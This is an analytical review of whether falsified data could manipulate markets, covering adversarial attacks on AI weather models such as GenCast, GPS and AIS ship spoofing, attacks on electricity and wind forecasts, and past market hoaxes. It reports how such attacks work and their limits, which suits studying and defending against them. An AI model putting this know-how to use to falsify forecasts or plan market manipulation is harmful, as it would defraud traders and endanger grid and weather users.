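Ueyama and colleagues studied weather control, looking for small changes to the real atmosphere that might reduce dangerous rain. They needed changes with a believable physical effect, and used Imgrund and colleagues' attack as a comparison. They applied the attack to all 219 events worldwide in 2022 that exceeded their extreme-rain threshold, altering only temperature and wind, and only 12 hours before the rain. The attack removed an average of 95% of the forecast rain in the target areas, and every grid point that had been above the threshold dropped below it.

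This confirms, with a different set of events, that the attack can make GenCast miss heavy rain. It doesn't repeat the harder experiment of making it forecast, two days ahead, weather that won't happen.

The changes looked physically wrong, however. Extreme rain forms mainly in the lower and middle atmosphere, but the attack made its largest changes higher up. The rain often disappeared without appearing elsewhere, whereas with Ueyama and colleagues' own method some of it moved to neighbouring areas. The attack also disturbed forecasts for the rest of the world, where its error was nearly five times that of the strongest version of their method, which still cut the rain by 85%. This suggests that the attack exploits faults in the model more than real sensitivities of the atmosphere.

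Ueyama and colleagues also applied the changes they had calculated for GenCast to GraphCast's inputs. This reduced the predicted rainfall in the cases from India and Brazil, but not by enough in a Japanese case involving a typhoon. The two models may therefore share some faults, possibly because both were trained on ERA5. Three cases are too few to tell how common such shared faults are.

Ueyama and colleagues did not run the altered data through a physics-based model, which would be the most informative experiment. If that model also predicted the false weather, comparing its forecast with the AI model's would offer no protection. Physics-based models need a starting state whose winds, temperatures and pressures are in balance, and Ueyama and colleagues expect that changes without this balance may quickly die away.

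Training a model on altered examples is the usual defence in other areas of AI, but Imgrund and colleagues think it would cost too much for large weather models or make them less accurate. Mahendran and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that a tiny difference in starting conditions should sometimes lead to very different weather, which a model that has learned to ignore tiny differences would miss. Defensive training has had modest results in simpler forecasters. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) describes attacks on models that predict ordinary series such as traffic or river flow. On San Francisco traffic data, an attack raised the average error from 0.012 to 0.069, and after defensive training the error under attack was still 0.065. On US births data, the attack had almost no effect with or without the training.

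Imgrund and colleagues recommend delaying large-scale use of AI weather models unless the data sources can be fully trusted. ECMWF had already begun running such a model by the time they published.

### How far the results carry

Both 2025 attacks altered the data after assimilation. A real intruder could alter only the readings from sources under their control, and the assimilation system would weigh these against everyone else's and spread each correction in a pattern determined by the system. The attack on GenCast depends on a precise pattern of small changes over the whole grid, in two successive analyses. Imgrund and colleagues argue that their cap on the noise is conservative, and that a polar satellite passes over every point about twice a day. This reasonably addresses the amount of noise, but it doesn't show that anyone could create the right pattern by changing one satellite's readings.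 None of these studies fed falsified satellite data through a working assimilation system and measured the resulting forecast.

The closest experiment to deliberate manipulation was a harmless test. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (Seo, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adjusts a model's starting state to fit observations. To check that the method responded properly, the researchers warmed or cooled scattered target temperatures high above the Tibetan Plateau by up to 5°C for one morning in March 2023. The starting state shifted in the same direction, roughly in proportion, including at points in between. Outside the region, the typical change stayed below about 0.08°C. The effect weakened over the ten-day forecast, although the warm and cold versions remained distinct. Crude changes to observations can therefore alter an AI forecast,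 but in this one case they had to be large, and their effect stayed mostly local and faded.

An attacker would also need access to the data. According to Arif and colleagues, hackers compromised four websites of the US agency NOAA in 2014 and temporarily disrupted its satellite images, but they are not known to have falsified any data. Imgrund and colleagues think an attack that falsifies observations is beyond typical cybercriminals and more plausible for a state, which might even operate the satellite itself.

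White-box access is realistic for published weather models but not for a trading firm's private one. Attackers who can't see inside a model normally probe it with many trial inputs. Imgrund and colleagues calculate that 1,000 trials, a low number for this approach, would take 500 days on a system that produces one forecast every 12 hours. The attacker could build an imitation of the model instead, but that would also be slow. Even with a public model, an attacker would not know the exact starting data in advance. The laboratory attacks used ERA5 data, but Seo and colleagues point out that ERA5 appears about five days late at best, so working forecasts start from other analyses with different averages and error patterns.

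New forecasts also replace old ones quickly, often every six or 12 hours as new observations arrive, so anyone who wanted to hide a hurricane would have to keep falsifying data for days. Imgrund and colleagues note that these frequent updates could also help the attacker, because each analysis builds on the last and false information could accumulate. A trader might not need days, since energy traders act on new forecasts within hours and a false one would only have to last until the position was closed. But a sudden 20°C change between runs would draw attention, especially if the physics-based forecast did not change.

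The GenCast tests are hard to apply to trading for two reasons. The grid points were one degree apart, about 110 km at the equator, so the results are a poor guide to the temperature at a particular airport. Imgrund and colleagues also took the median of only five runs, whereas ECMWF's physics-based ensemble has 50. Mahendran and colleagues suggest that combining several models could prevent any single change from misleading them all, but they haven't tested this.

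None of these studies measured a market price, a trade or a profit. Mahendran and colleagues only name commodity and energy trading as a possible motive. The experiments bear on two of the five conditions for profitable manipulation: whether false data gets past the checks and whether the forecast changes. The researchers also altered the data only after it had been assimilated. Crosier's finding that Kalshi's prices hardly react to revisions of a public forecast gives some reason to doubt that traders would follow a false one.

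### Models that read observations directly

Some newer models skip data assimilation, including GraphDOP and AIFS-DOP, which use an approach ECMWF calls direct observation prediction. GraphDOP learned from satellite measurements and weather-station readings, without ERA5 or any other gridded estimate, and predicts future readings from past ones. According to Gupta and colleagues, results from such models are still preliminary and mostly useful at shorter range.

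Skipping assimilation would remove one of the main obstacles to the attacks above. Imgrund and colleagues point out that someone with white-box access could then calculate how each individual observation affects the forecast. Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025) did this calculation in *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP* to check that GraphDOP makes physical sense. For the temperature 12 hours ahead on Kerguelen, a remote island in the southern Indian Ocean, the most influential satellite readings lay to the west, where the prevailing wind comes from. For a storm that reached Ireland in November 2022, the influential readings were just west of Ireland one day before and further out over the Atlantic two and three days before.

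This kind of calculation would also help a defender. A forecaster who doubts a prediction could see which readings produced it and check each one, which is difficult after assimilation has blended them. No experiment described here attacked a direct-observation model, so it's unknown whether such a model would be easier or harder to mislead than GenCast.

The calculation is also possible for physics-based models. As Laloyaux and colleagues explain, forecasting centres have long calculated how sensitive these models' forecasts are to individual observations, and ECMWF's assimilation system depends on the same mathematics. This weakens Mahendran and colleagues' argument that physics-based models are impractical to attack because finding the harmful changes would take too much time and computing power. Physics-based models may therefore be harder to attack mainly because of the computation required,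 unless they also lack the faults that the GenCast attack seems to exploit.

### When sensors go missing

Gupta and colleagues built HealDA, an AI system that does only the assimilation step. It produces a global analysis in under a second from about 10 million satellite and conventional readings taken over 24 hours. Other AI models can forecast from this analysis, and they lose less than a day of useful range compared with starting from ERA5.

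The 2022 test data had gaps, some a month long, in the readings from microwave satellite instruments. Gupta and colleagues suspect a data-processing mistake. During the gaps, the error in HealDA's analysis rose by about 5–10% for most variables. Estimates related to air pressure in the middle atmosphere varied more, and the error had sharp spikes during an outage in May 2022.

Missing data is easier to handle than false data, because HealDA receives a marker wherever observations are absent but not where a reading is false. The result is still useful for defence, because a centre that suspected one satellite might lose only a little accuracy by ignoring it for a while, and so would have less reason to keep using doubtful data.

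HealDA uses only a 24-hour window of observations, with no background forecast to carry information forward from before that window. Long outages therefore affect it more than they would a conventional system. Gupta and colleagues tried adding a background but left it out because it improved results by only about 10%. A background would also carry earlier false readings into the next analysis. Without one, a false reading drops out of HealDA's estimates within a day.

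## How exposed are crop, shipping and energy forecasts to false data?

Traders of grain, oil and electricity combine weather forecasts with other data, such as satellite images of fields and storage tanks and the radio signals that ships broadcast. False data is common in ship tracking, mostly because shipowners hide sanctioned cargoes and armed forces appear to interfere with satellite navigation. The evidence on false data in electricity and wind forecasts comes from laboratory studies, and there is hardly any on crops. There is no known case of anyone making a trading profit from false data in any of these areas.

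### Crops

A harvest forecast multiplies the area planted with a crop by the expected yield per hectare, and satellite images help estimate both. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, the first of which launched in 2015, take images often enough and in enough detail to show what is growing in part of a field, because crops differ in colour and in when they turn green and ripen. According to *Multimodal Crop Type Classification Fusing Multi-Spectral Satellite Time Series* (2022), a map of crop types improves estimates of the planted area and lets forecasters use a separate yield model for each crop.

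*FARM* (2025) adapts a general model of satellite images to estimate canola yield for every pixel on the Canadian Prairies. The adapted model gives most weight to images from the growth stages that matter most for the crop. Yield models often use weather records too, so false weather data could reach them. But they use a whole season's weather, so one false day would probably change little.

Three searches of a large preprint archive and one web search found no study that tested a crop-yield or crop-type model with altered images. Agricultural journals may contain some.

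The nearest recent evidence concerns models that label how land has changed between two satellite images of the same place. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026), researchers attacked six such models by altering both images. By the study's criteria, their strongest method succeeded in changing the output in 80–99% of trials on two sets of images. On a third set, from the Landsat satellites, it succeeded in 59–84% of trials for three of the models. The Landsat results are probably the best guide to crop forecasting, since those images are closer to what crop forecasters use. Random noise succeeded in at most 0.1% of trials.

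The strongest methods need white-box access to the model, and the attacker would also have to get the altered images to the forecaster. *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (Czaja, Fendley and colleagues, 2018), an early study of attacks on satellite image models, covers only changes to digital files. It does consider a model given several images of the same place, as crop models are. A false impression of a field would have to last through a series of images taken over months.

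A regional forecast also averages many fields. To lower it by 5%, someone would have to halve the estimated yield on a tenth of the land. Even then, the price of grain would move only if enough traders believed that forecast over the others. Like the rainfall policies in Colorado, an insurance policy that paid out based on a satellite measure of vegetation would be more exposed.

### Counting tankers and barrels

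Ships of more than 300 gross tons, and all passenger ships, must carry a transponder for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts their identity, position, speed and course. Coastal stations and satellites pick up the signals. Data firms such as Kpler and Vortexa use them to work out where tankers have loaded and when their oil will arrive.

Firms use images of storage tanks to estimate how much oil is held on land. Many crude oil tanks have a roof that floats on the oil, so the shadow inside the tank shows how full it is. Windward's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026), a daily bulletin from a maritime data firm, reported in September that tank images showed falling stocks at the Saudi port of Yanbu after a pipeline closed. The land-change experiments did not involve tanks, so they provide little evidence about how easily altered images would mislead a stock estimate.

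A ship's AIS transponder broadcasts whatever position its GPS receiver calculates. Civilian GPS signals usually carry no encryption or authentication, so a stronger false signal can take over the receiver and make the ship broadcast a false position.

Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, looked for this kind of signal spoofing in the tracks of more than 367,000 ships between late November 2024 and early February 2025. Their program predicted each ship's next position from its speed and heading, and flagged reports more than 5 km from the prediction, speeds above 60 knots and positions on land. They counted an episode when at least 70% of a ship's reports over half an hour were flagged. They then searched for places where several ships had episodes at the same time, because a transmitter on shore or in the air shifts the reported positions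 of many ships at once, while a faulty or deliberately falsified transponder signal affects only its own ship.

The study found 17,936 episodes of suspected spoofing on 2,663 ships, under 1% of the total, and 31 places where episodes clustered. The evidence of spoofing is strong at 22 of these places, and outside reports support 13 of those. One was the Strait of Hormuz, where the interference lasted for days at a time more than a year before the 2026 Iran war. The method seems to raise few false alarms, since it never flagged more than 1% of ships in 22 of the world's busiest ports with no reported spoofing. It misses position shifts of less than 5 km and episodes shorter than half an hour, so the true number is probably higher. It also can't show who sent the signals.

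Most of these interference episodes would hardly affect a count of cargoes. Half lasted 40 minutes or less, while a tanker's voyage takes days or weeks, and a reported position that jumps inland and back is obviously wrong. Longer interference is a bigger problem, and two of the places where it persisted, the Black Sea and the Strait of Hormuz, are major oil routes.

*SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) describes suspected spoofing off Fort Lauderdale in December 2025 and Amsterdam in January 2026, and repeatedly around Murmansk, the Baltic, the Black Sea and Haifa. These cases are hypotheses based on implausible ship movements. By November 2026, jamming near the Strait of Hormuz was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day, according to *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026). Jamming drowns out satellite signals and leaves gaps in the data, whereas spoofing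 adds false positions.

### Why ships send false positions

Shipowners also falsify their ships' positions. Raymaker and colleagues compared their data with American, European and British sanctions lists and found that 16 to 215 sanctioned ships had probably reported false positions, depending on how strictly they defined an anomaly. Most of the ships they linked to sanctions were oil tankers. One, the *Hyperion*, reported positions on land near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route reported normal ones.

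A ship that broadcasts a false position keeps its signal going. Switching the transponder off is simpler but alarms insurers and ports. People near the ship can see where it really is, so the deception only works on distant observers, and Raymaker and colleagues count commodity trackers among them. The false reports therefore corrupt data that oil traders buy, but the owner's profit comes from delivering the oil and does not depend on how traders react.

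In November 2026, signals purportedly from an Iranian supertanker called the *Khat Shekan* appeared on MarineTraffic and other public tracking sites. Within a day they showed the ship beyond the American naval blockade outside the Strait of Hormuz, which would have made it the first to get through since the United States reimposed the blockade in July. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) cites analysts who thought the position was very likely fake and that the ship might not exist. It had no earlier voyages and no International Maritime Organization number, which a ship keeps for its whole working life. FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026) reports that the tracking firm TankerTrackers declared the signal false within hours and that satellite images showed no such ship.

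Analysts suggested that Iran was showing how easily it could confuse the people who monitor the oil trade. Nobody has publicly established who sent the signals, and gCaptain mentions no suspicious trades. A tanker of that size carries about 2 million barrels, less than a day of Saudi exports through the strait that September, so the cargo itself would have barely affected the oil price. News that Iran had broken the blockade might have moved the price much more.

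Many ships disappear from tracking data because they switch off their transponders. In August 2026 Kpler estimated that about 80% of the traffic through Hormuz over two weeks had sailed with transponders off, according to FleetLeaks' *Hormuz Oil Traffic Goes 'Dark' as US Flips Iran's Playbook* (2026). The tankers were trying to avoid Iranian drones, and the US military supported the crossings. Hilotin's *Hormuz shipping mystery* reports that only three commodity ships visibly crossed on 22 September, against a recent average of about 15 a day. Yet over six days around then, Saudi crude moving through the strait averaged 2.9 million barrels a day, four times the August figure. A model that counted only the visible ships would have shown supply collapsing.

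### How data firms correct for false and missing signals

Firms check AIS against sources that a ship's crew can't control. TankerTrackers identifies tankers in satellite images, and used this method to estimate that crude loadings on Saudi Arabia's east coast had risen sevenfold in a month. Windward lists visible and "dark" crossings separately. Sharma (2026) points out in *Dark Transits in Hormuz* that radar can still detect a ship without AIS. *Pairing AIS with RF* (2026) studies how to match AIS messages with radio-frequency detections of ships, which could reveal a ship whose radio emissions come from somewhere other than its reported position.

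Identity records help too. The *Khat Shekan* did not appear on Kpler or Vortexa, possibly because they filter out ships with no history, though neither firm has made its reasons public. Images are an imperfect check because laboratory attacks have also fooled models that analyze them. *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) cites earlier research that found white-box attacks effective on both optical and radar images.

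A manipulator could probably get a false ship onto a free tracking website, but would find it harder to get one into the services that large traders pay for. The oil price would also have to react before somebody exposed the signal. The *Khat Shekan* signal was exposed within hours, though a program trading directly on raw AIS data might have acted sooner. The manipulator could easily close a position, since oil futures trade in very large volumes. The main difficulty would be moving the price, because one cargo is small next to world supply. No known false ship signal has produced a profitable trade.

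### Electricity demand and wind

Grid operators must match supply to demand at every moment, so they plan a day ahead which power stations to run. They forecast demand from past demand, the calendar and the expected temperature, and wind power from predicted wind speeds. Other companies use forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine to predict the price of electricity.

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) is one of the earliest studies of false data in electricity demand forecasts. It used Swiss data and assumed an attacker who could change only the temperature forecasts that an operator gets from an online weather service. The attacker did not know the forecasting model's parameters. In one version, the attacker trained an imitation model on the same kind of historical data as the operator's. In the other, the attacker sent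 trial inputs to the real model.

In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) assumed white-box access to two kinds of model and altered the input wind speeds by at most about 0.5 metres per second. One kind predicted the output of single wind farms from a series of wind speeds, and the other predicted output for all of Germany from weather maps.

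| Study | Forecast | Largest change to the inputs | Normal error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Swiss electricity demand | 4°F | 1.5–1.7% of demand | 9–13% |
| Heinrich and colleagues | Output of single wind farms | About 0.5 m/s | 12.9% of capacity | 15.3% |
| Heinrich and colleagues | Wind output across Germany | About 0.5 m/s | 5.2% of capacity | 46.2% |

Germany had 63.9 gigawatts of wind capacity in 2021, so the 46% error in the German forecast under attack would be about 30 gigawatts. Heinrich and colleagues calculated that a change of 0.5 metres per second should never alter a typical turbine's output by more than 10% of its capacity, so most of the error must come from the model rather than the physics of wind. Each German forecast used five hourly maps of 8,500 points, which probably let the attack add together many small changes. Random noise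 of the same size had almost no effect. Training the model on altered maps cut its error under attack to 7.8% but raised its error on unaltered maps to 6.2%.

To profit, an attacker would need a believable false forecast more than a large error. Heinrich and colleagues could make the German model's forecasts rise, fall, stay flat or zigzag almost at will. The single-farm model needed input changes about twenty times larger before its forecasts closely followed a chosen pattern.

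Chen and colleagues' attacker knew less, but the study made two assumptions that helped the attacker. The imitation model was trained on exactly the same data as the operator's, and it might have worked less well with different data. The operator also relied on a single weather service. An operator with a second source might well notice a change of 4°F, which is larger than the typical error of 2.7°F that Crosier measured for one American public forecast. A change of 1°F would be harder to spot, and it still moved the demand forecast by more than 500 megawatts at times, on a system that normally uses 6,500 to 9,500 megawatts.

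They also simulated the effects on a simplified grid with seven generators and no transmission limits. When the attack lowered the demand forecast, using temperature changes of up to 4°F, the operator scheduled too few power stations, and some customers lost power in the simulation on 19 to 22 of the 70 days tested. When the attack raised the forecast, the operator ran more stations than necessary, which raised costs. Real operators have more ways to recover, including imports from neighbouring countries.

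### What later energy studies add

Most later work has tested other forecasts or other kinds of access. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) considers false weather inputs while an operator restores power after a blackout, and assumes the attacker can query a forecasting service online. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) deals with false entries in past demand records, which make a model trained on them overestimate demand. Gaining access to those records is probably harder than changing a public weather feed.

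Even ordinary sensor faults can make forecasts much worse. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, tested models against faults such as drifting, frozen or missing readings, using four data sets, one of them from a wind turbine. Models that did best on clean data sometimes deteriorated sharply, so a model's published accuracy is a poor guide to how it handles bad inputs. The faults were artificial, and the researchers chose their severity for comparison, not to match how often they occur.

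Few studies have estimated the financial cost of a false forecast. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, studied factories that save money by using more electricity when it is cheap. They built a model of German day-ahead prices, assumed white-box access to it, and altered its inputs to make cheap hours look expensive and vice versa. Large changes could wipe out the savings compared with running at a constant rate, but the factories kept about 90% of those savings when the changes were small enough to be hard to notice.

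A factory needs to know which hours have the cheapest electricity, but it can tolerate a forecast that gets the exact prices wrong. Kortmann and Cramer found that the direction of the changes mattered as well as their size, so the large forecast errors in the earlier studies can't be converted directly into losses. In previous work that also covered battery trading, they found that attacks could cause significant losses even when the attacker didn't know the price model.

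A misled factory buys power at the wrong hour from whoever is selling, so the attacker profits only by holding a position that benefits from the mistake. One factory's mistake would barely move a national price. Misleading a grid operator could move the price more, but the direction may be hard to predict. In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Energy Storage Facility* (2022), a simulation using Texas data, false inputs raised the cost of generation overall but lowered it in some hours.

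These experiments give good evidence for only the second of the five conditions for profit, that the forecast can change by enough to matter. They generally assume the first, since the researchers placed the false data in the inputs themselves. None measured what an attacker could earn, and Heinrich and colleagues raise market manipulation only as a possibility. A manipulator would also have to act quickly, because actual demand and wind output become known within a day. The operator would then learn that the forecast was wrong, but might not be able to tell manipulation from an honest mistake in the weather forecast.

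## What have false news reports done to real markets?

False news reports usually last for minutes or hours, often less time than a false electricity forecast, but several have moved prices across the whole US stock market. Some people have invented news to make money and others to make a political point, and in one case journalists and traders seem to have passed on a mistake. Only the first kind is manipulation for profit, but the others also show how fast markets react to a false report and how fast they recover.

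| Event | Date | Effect on prices | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake press release about Emulex, a technology company | 25 August 2000 | Emulex shares fell 59% in 16 minutes | Closed above the earlier price the same day |
| Hijacked Associated Press account | 23 April 2013 | S&P 500 fell about 1% in two or three minutes | About seven minutes |
| Fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon | 22 May 2023 | S&P 500 fell about 0.3% | Soon after officials denied it |
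| Hijacked account of the US securities regulator | 9 January 2024 | Bitcoin rose by more than $1,000 | Fell by more than $2,000 after the denial |
| False report of a pause in US tariffs | 7 April 2025 | US shares swung by about 8% | Under half an hour |
| Fake takeover bid for Touchstone Exploration | Before March 2025 | None, because the bid never reached the market | – |

### Hoaxes made for profit

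In August 2000, Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old student, sold short 3,000 Emulex shares at about $80 each, meaning he sold borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. Instead the price rose above $113, and he faced a loss of more than $97,000. Jakob had recently worked for Internet Wire, a company that distributes press releases, and he emailed it a fake press release that appeared to come from Emulex. In it he claimed that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, was investigating Emulex's accounts, that its chief executive had resigned, and that a reported profit would become a loss (SEC, 2000).

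Internet Wire published the release at 9:30 a.m. the next day, but the price collapsed only after a news service put the claims in a headline at 10:13. Traders probably trusted the news service more or hadn't seen the original. The price fell from $103.94 to $43 before Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29.

Jakob profited from both the fall and the recovery in the share price. He bought back the shares he owed just before the halt, for a profit of about $54,000. Minutes later he bought 3,500 more, which he sold three days later for a profit of $186,000. More than three quarters of his gain came from the recovery, which he could count on because he knew the news was false.

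The SEC sued him six days after the hoax, and the FBI arrested him. He pleaded guilty to securities fraud and wire fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 44 months in prison, according to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001). In the civil case he had to give up his gains and the $97,000 loss he had avoided, about $353,000 with interest, which the SEC (2001) said would go to the investors he had defrauded. He also paid a penalty of $102,642. In total he had to pay about $456,000 on a benefit of $338,000, which is a weaker deterrent than the Colorado farmers faced. Leaving prison aside, such a scheme would lose money on average only if the chance of getting caught were above about 74%.

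The profit motive is less well documented in the January 2024 hack of the SEC's account on X, formerly Twitter. The hackers announced in the SEC chairman's name that the agency had approved exchange-traded funds that hold Bitcoin. Bitcoin's price rose, then fell by about twice as much when the SEC regained the account and denied the news. Anyone who knew the plan could have profited from both moves, as Jakob did in his case.

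Eric Council Jr. of Alabama had helped by taking control of the phone number linked to the account. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit aggravated identity theft, and a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $50,000, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Man Sentenced in Hack of SEC X Account*. Prosecutors said the group aimed to manipulate the price of Bitcoin, but they described no trades by its members. The only income they attributed to Council was about $50,000 in fees for hijacking phone numbers. The conviction is good evidence that people will pay for a false announcement from a trusted account, but not that anyone made money by trading on this one.

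In the most recent prosecution, the false story never reached the market. Christopher Woolcott, from south-east London, bought almost £70,000 of shares in Touchstone Exploration, a Canadian oil and gas company, between May and November 2024. He then posed as a private equity firm and offered to buy the company for £154 million, about twice its market value. If investors had believed the bid, he might have gained around £70,000. His barrister said that he was trying to recover losses on the shares.

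Woolcott told investigators that he had used ChatGPT for document templates and guidance, according to Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026). Colliander (2026), in the Swedish report *Lät ChatGPT fejka miljardbud*, writes that ChatGPT produced the bid documents. Either way, ChatGPT helped with a traditional kind of forgery but did not make it convincing. Touchstone's executives soon noticed inconsistencies, and the chief executive thought a cash offer at nearly double the share price was too good to be true. Woolcott met him in person under another false name and pressed for a public announcement, but the company never made one.

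He pleaded guilty to one count of fraud and three of forgery, according to *Man pleads guilty to fraud and forgery offences* by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator. On 10 November 2026 a judge sentenced him to two years in prison, suspended for two years, according to the FCA's *Man sentenced over £154m fake takeover bid targeting UK-listed company* (2026). He must also do 200 hours of unpaid work and pay just over £4,600 in costs, Colliander reports.

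Investigators linked the phone numbers of three of his invented characters to a single handset, and they also used the records of share trades that firms report to the regulator. A hoaxer usually has to trade to profit from a false story, and the trade leaves evidence. Jakob's position was also easy to connect to him, unlike the winning bets on the Paris thermometer.

### A political hijacking, an unexplained image and an apparent mistake

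In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported Syrian president Bashar al-Assad, claimed responsibility. American prosecutors later charged Ahmad Umar Agha and Firas Dardar with hacking for the group, according to the Justice Department's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army*. The prosecutors also accused Dardar of extorting money from businesses, but did not allege that anyone had traded on the false tweet.

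A grand jury indicted both men in 2018, and the charges remain allegations. KSL's *2 Syrian nationals indicted in pro-Assad hacking scheme* reported that they were still at large and that a third man had pleaded guilty in 2016 to a limited role. On the day of the tweet, Quartz's *Someone could have just made a ton of money* speculated that someone might have profited from it. Everything prosecutors have published about the hijacking points to propaganda as the motive.

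The motive behind the Pentagon picture is unknown. On 22 May 2023 a Facebook account that also posted QAnon conspiracy material shared an image of a large plume of smoke and said it was near the Pentagon. The Russian state broadcaster RT, the financial site ZeroHedge and an account posing as a Bloomberg news feed then spread the image on Twitter. Local police said there had been no explosion. Nick Waters, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, pointed out that a fence in the picture blended into the crowd barriers.

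The Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023) called it possibly the first AI-generated image to move the market. Neither the use of AI nor the effect on the market is certain. People suspected AI because of visual faults, such as those in the fence, but Fortune (2023) reported that nobody knew who had created the image or why. A fall of 0.3% is small enough to happen on an ordinary morning, but the low came while the picture was circulating and the index rebounded as the denials arrived, so a connection is likely.

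The false tariff report of April 2025 probably began as a misunderstanding. At about 8:30 a.m. on 7 April, a Fox News interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, whether President Trump would consider pausing his new tariffs for 90 days. Hassett replied only that the president would decide. According to Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025), the first known false version appeared at around 10:11 on Hammer Capital, an X account with about 1,100 followers. The post said that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China.

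About two minutes later Walter Bloomberg, an account with more than 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News, repeated the claim. The account had also carried the Pentagon story two years earlier. The television channel CNBC then showed the claim in a banner, and Reuters published a story that cited CNBC. The White House denied the claim. PolitiFact reports that CNBC corrected itself on air within about 20 minutes of its first report, and that Reuters withdrew its story.

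Whoever ran the Hammer Capital account told reporters the information came from "trading desks" but would not elaborate. The Associated Press' *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets* (2025) concluded that somebody had apparently misinterpreted Hassett's remarks. That is the most likely explanation, although reporters did not establish who ran the account or whether that person held shares.

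It is also hard to tell how much of the swing the post caused. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) describes a swing of 8% in about 30 minutes. Michigan Public quotes an estimate of $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, but that period starts three minutes before the first known post. Either the rumour was already circulating among traders, as the account holder implied, or something else caused part of the movement. Shares had been falling for days because of the tariffs, so traders were unusually ready to believe good news.

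### Did trading programs cause the falls?

Many accounts of the 2013 fall blame programs that read the news and trade on it automatically. The Press Herald reported at the time that such automatic trading made up more than half of all US stock trading. Joe Fox, who founded an online broker, told the newspaper that people could not have sold so quickly. *With One False Tweet, Computer-Based Hack Crash Led to Real Panic* (Gambini, 2015), a university summary of research by University at Buffalo professor Tero Karppi, says the speed of the fall led people to classify it as computer-driven.

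The speed of the selling is good evidence that programs did much of it, but much weaker evidence that they were reacting to the tweet itself. A program that only follows prices and waiting orders will also sell within a fraction of a second if buyers suddenly disappear. Some experts told the Press Herald that human traders paused to read the tweet and programs reacted to the pause. Joe Saluzzi, a stockbroker and critic of high-speed trading, thought programs might have sold in response to the tweet itself.

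The timing of the fall could help to decide between these explanations, but the accounts differ too much to settle it. KQED puts the tweet at 1:07 p.m., while the Press Herald puts it at 1:08 and says that shares started falling immediately. A trader's blog post, *Twitter caused the Stock Market to Crash! (not really)*, reports from price charts that the selling began about two minutes after the tweet. If the blog is right, programs reading the Associated Press account directly probably didn't trigger the fall, since they would have reacted in well under a second. A program that waited for a story to spread could still have triggered it, because it would have reacted more slowly, and Twitter users repeated this story 4,000 times in under five minutes.

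It is also uncertain how many trading programs were reading Twitter. Thomson Reuters sold one of the more popular news feeds for such programs. Ron Brown, who ran that business, said the feed left out Twitter because the messages contained too much noise and too little context. Other firms did monitor Twitter, and Bloomberg had just added it to its terminals, the screens on which professional traders follow the news. Privacy International's *False tweet sparks market crash via automated trading* says the exact workings of the trading programs are unknown. Settling the matter would take exchange records that identify the firms behind the first sell orders, along with evidence of what made their programs sell.

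Other events also weaken the argument that the speed of the 2013 fall points to trading programs. Michigan Public cites CNN's report that traders were cheering on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange a minute after the first known tariff post, so people can react to a rumour within a minute. Emulex lost more than half its value in 16 minutes in 2000, and the SEC attributed this to a news headline without mentioning trading programs. People and programs probably both contributed to the 2013 fall, but the public evidence does not show how much each contributed.

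Irene Aldridge, a consultant on automated trading, said that most news-reading programs at that time just counted positive and negative words. Programs built on large language models can interpret a whole report, and *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tests whether that makes them harder to fool.

### How far false stories move prices, and for how long

Newspapers often measure the damage from a false story by the market value it "wiped out", which overstates it. KQED quoted a Reuters estimate of $136.5 billion for the 2013 tweet. That figure applies the fall in price to every share in the S&P 500, including those nobody sold. The Press Herald reported that investors had unloaded $134 billion worth of stock, mistaking the fall in value for the amount sold.

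Emulex's market value fell by $2.2 billion, but the SEC reported that only 2.3 million shares changed hands during the collapse. The price fell by $61 a share, so the sellers lost at most about $140 million, and buyers who held until the recovery gained much of that. Jakob's profit was about 0.01% of the fall in market value. A hoaxer's profit depends on the size of the position they can afford and close in time, so even a hoax that moves the whole market may earn them little.

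Researchers usually measure the effect of false stories with an event study. They collect many cases and compare each price with the price they would expect given the movement of the wider market. The difference is the abnormal return. Wang and Saxena describe the evidence of abnormal returns from social-media manipulation as well established.

These six events can't show the average effect of a false report on prices, because most are famous for having moved them. The exception, Touchstone, became public only because Woolcott was prosecuted. False stories that nobody believed are mostly missing from the record, which makes hoaxes look more powerful than they are. The record also lacks successful hoaxes that nobody detected, so hoaxes look less profitable than they are.

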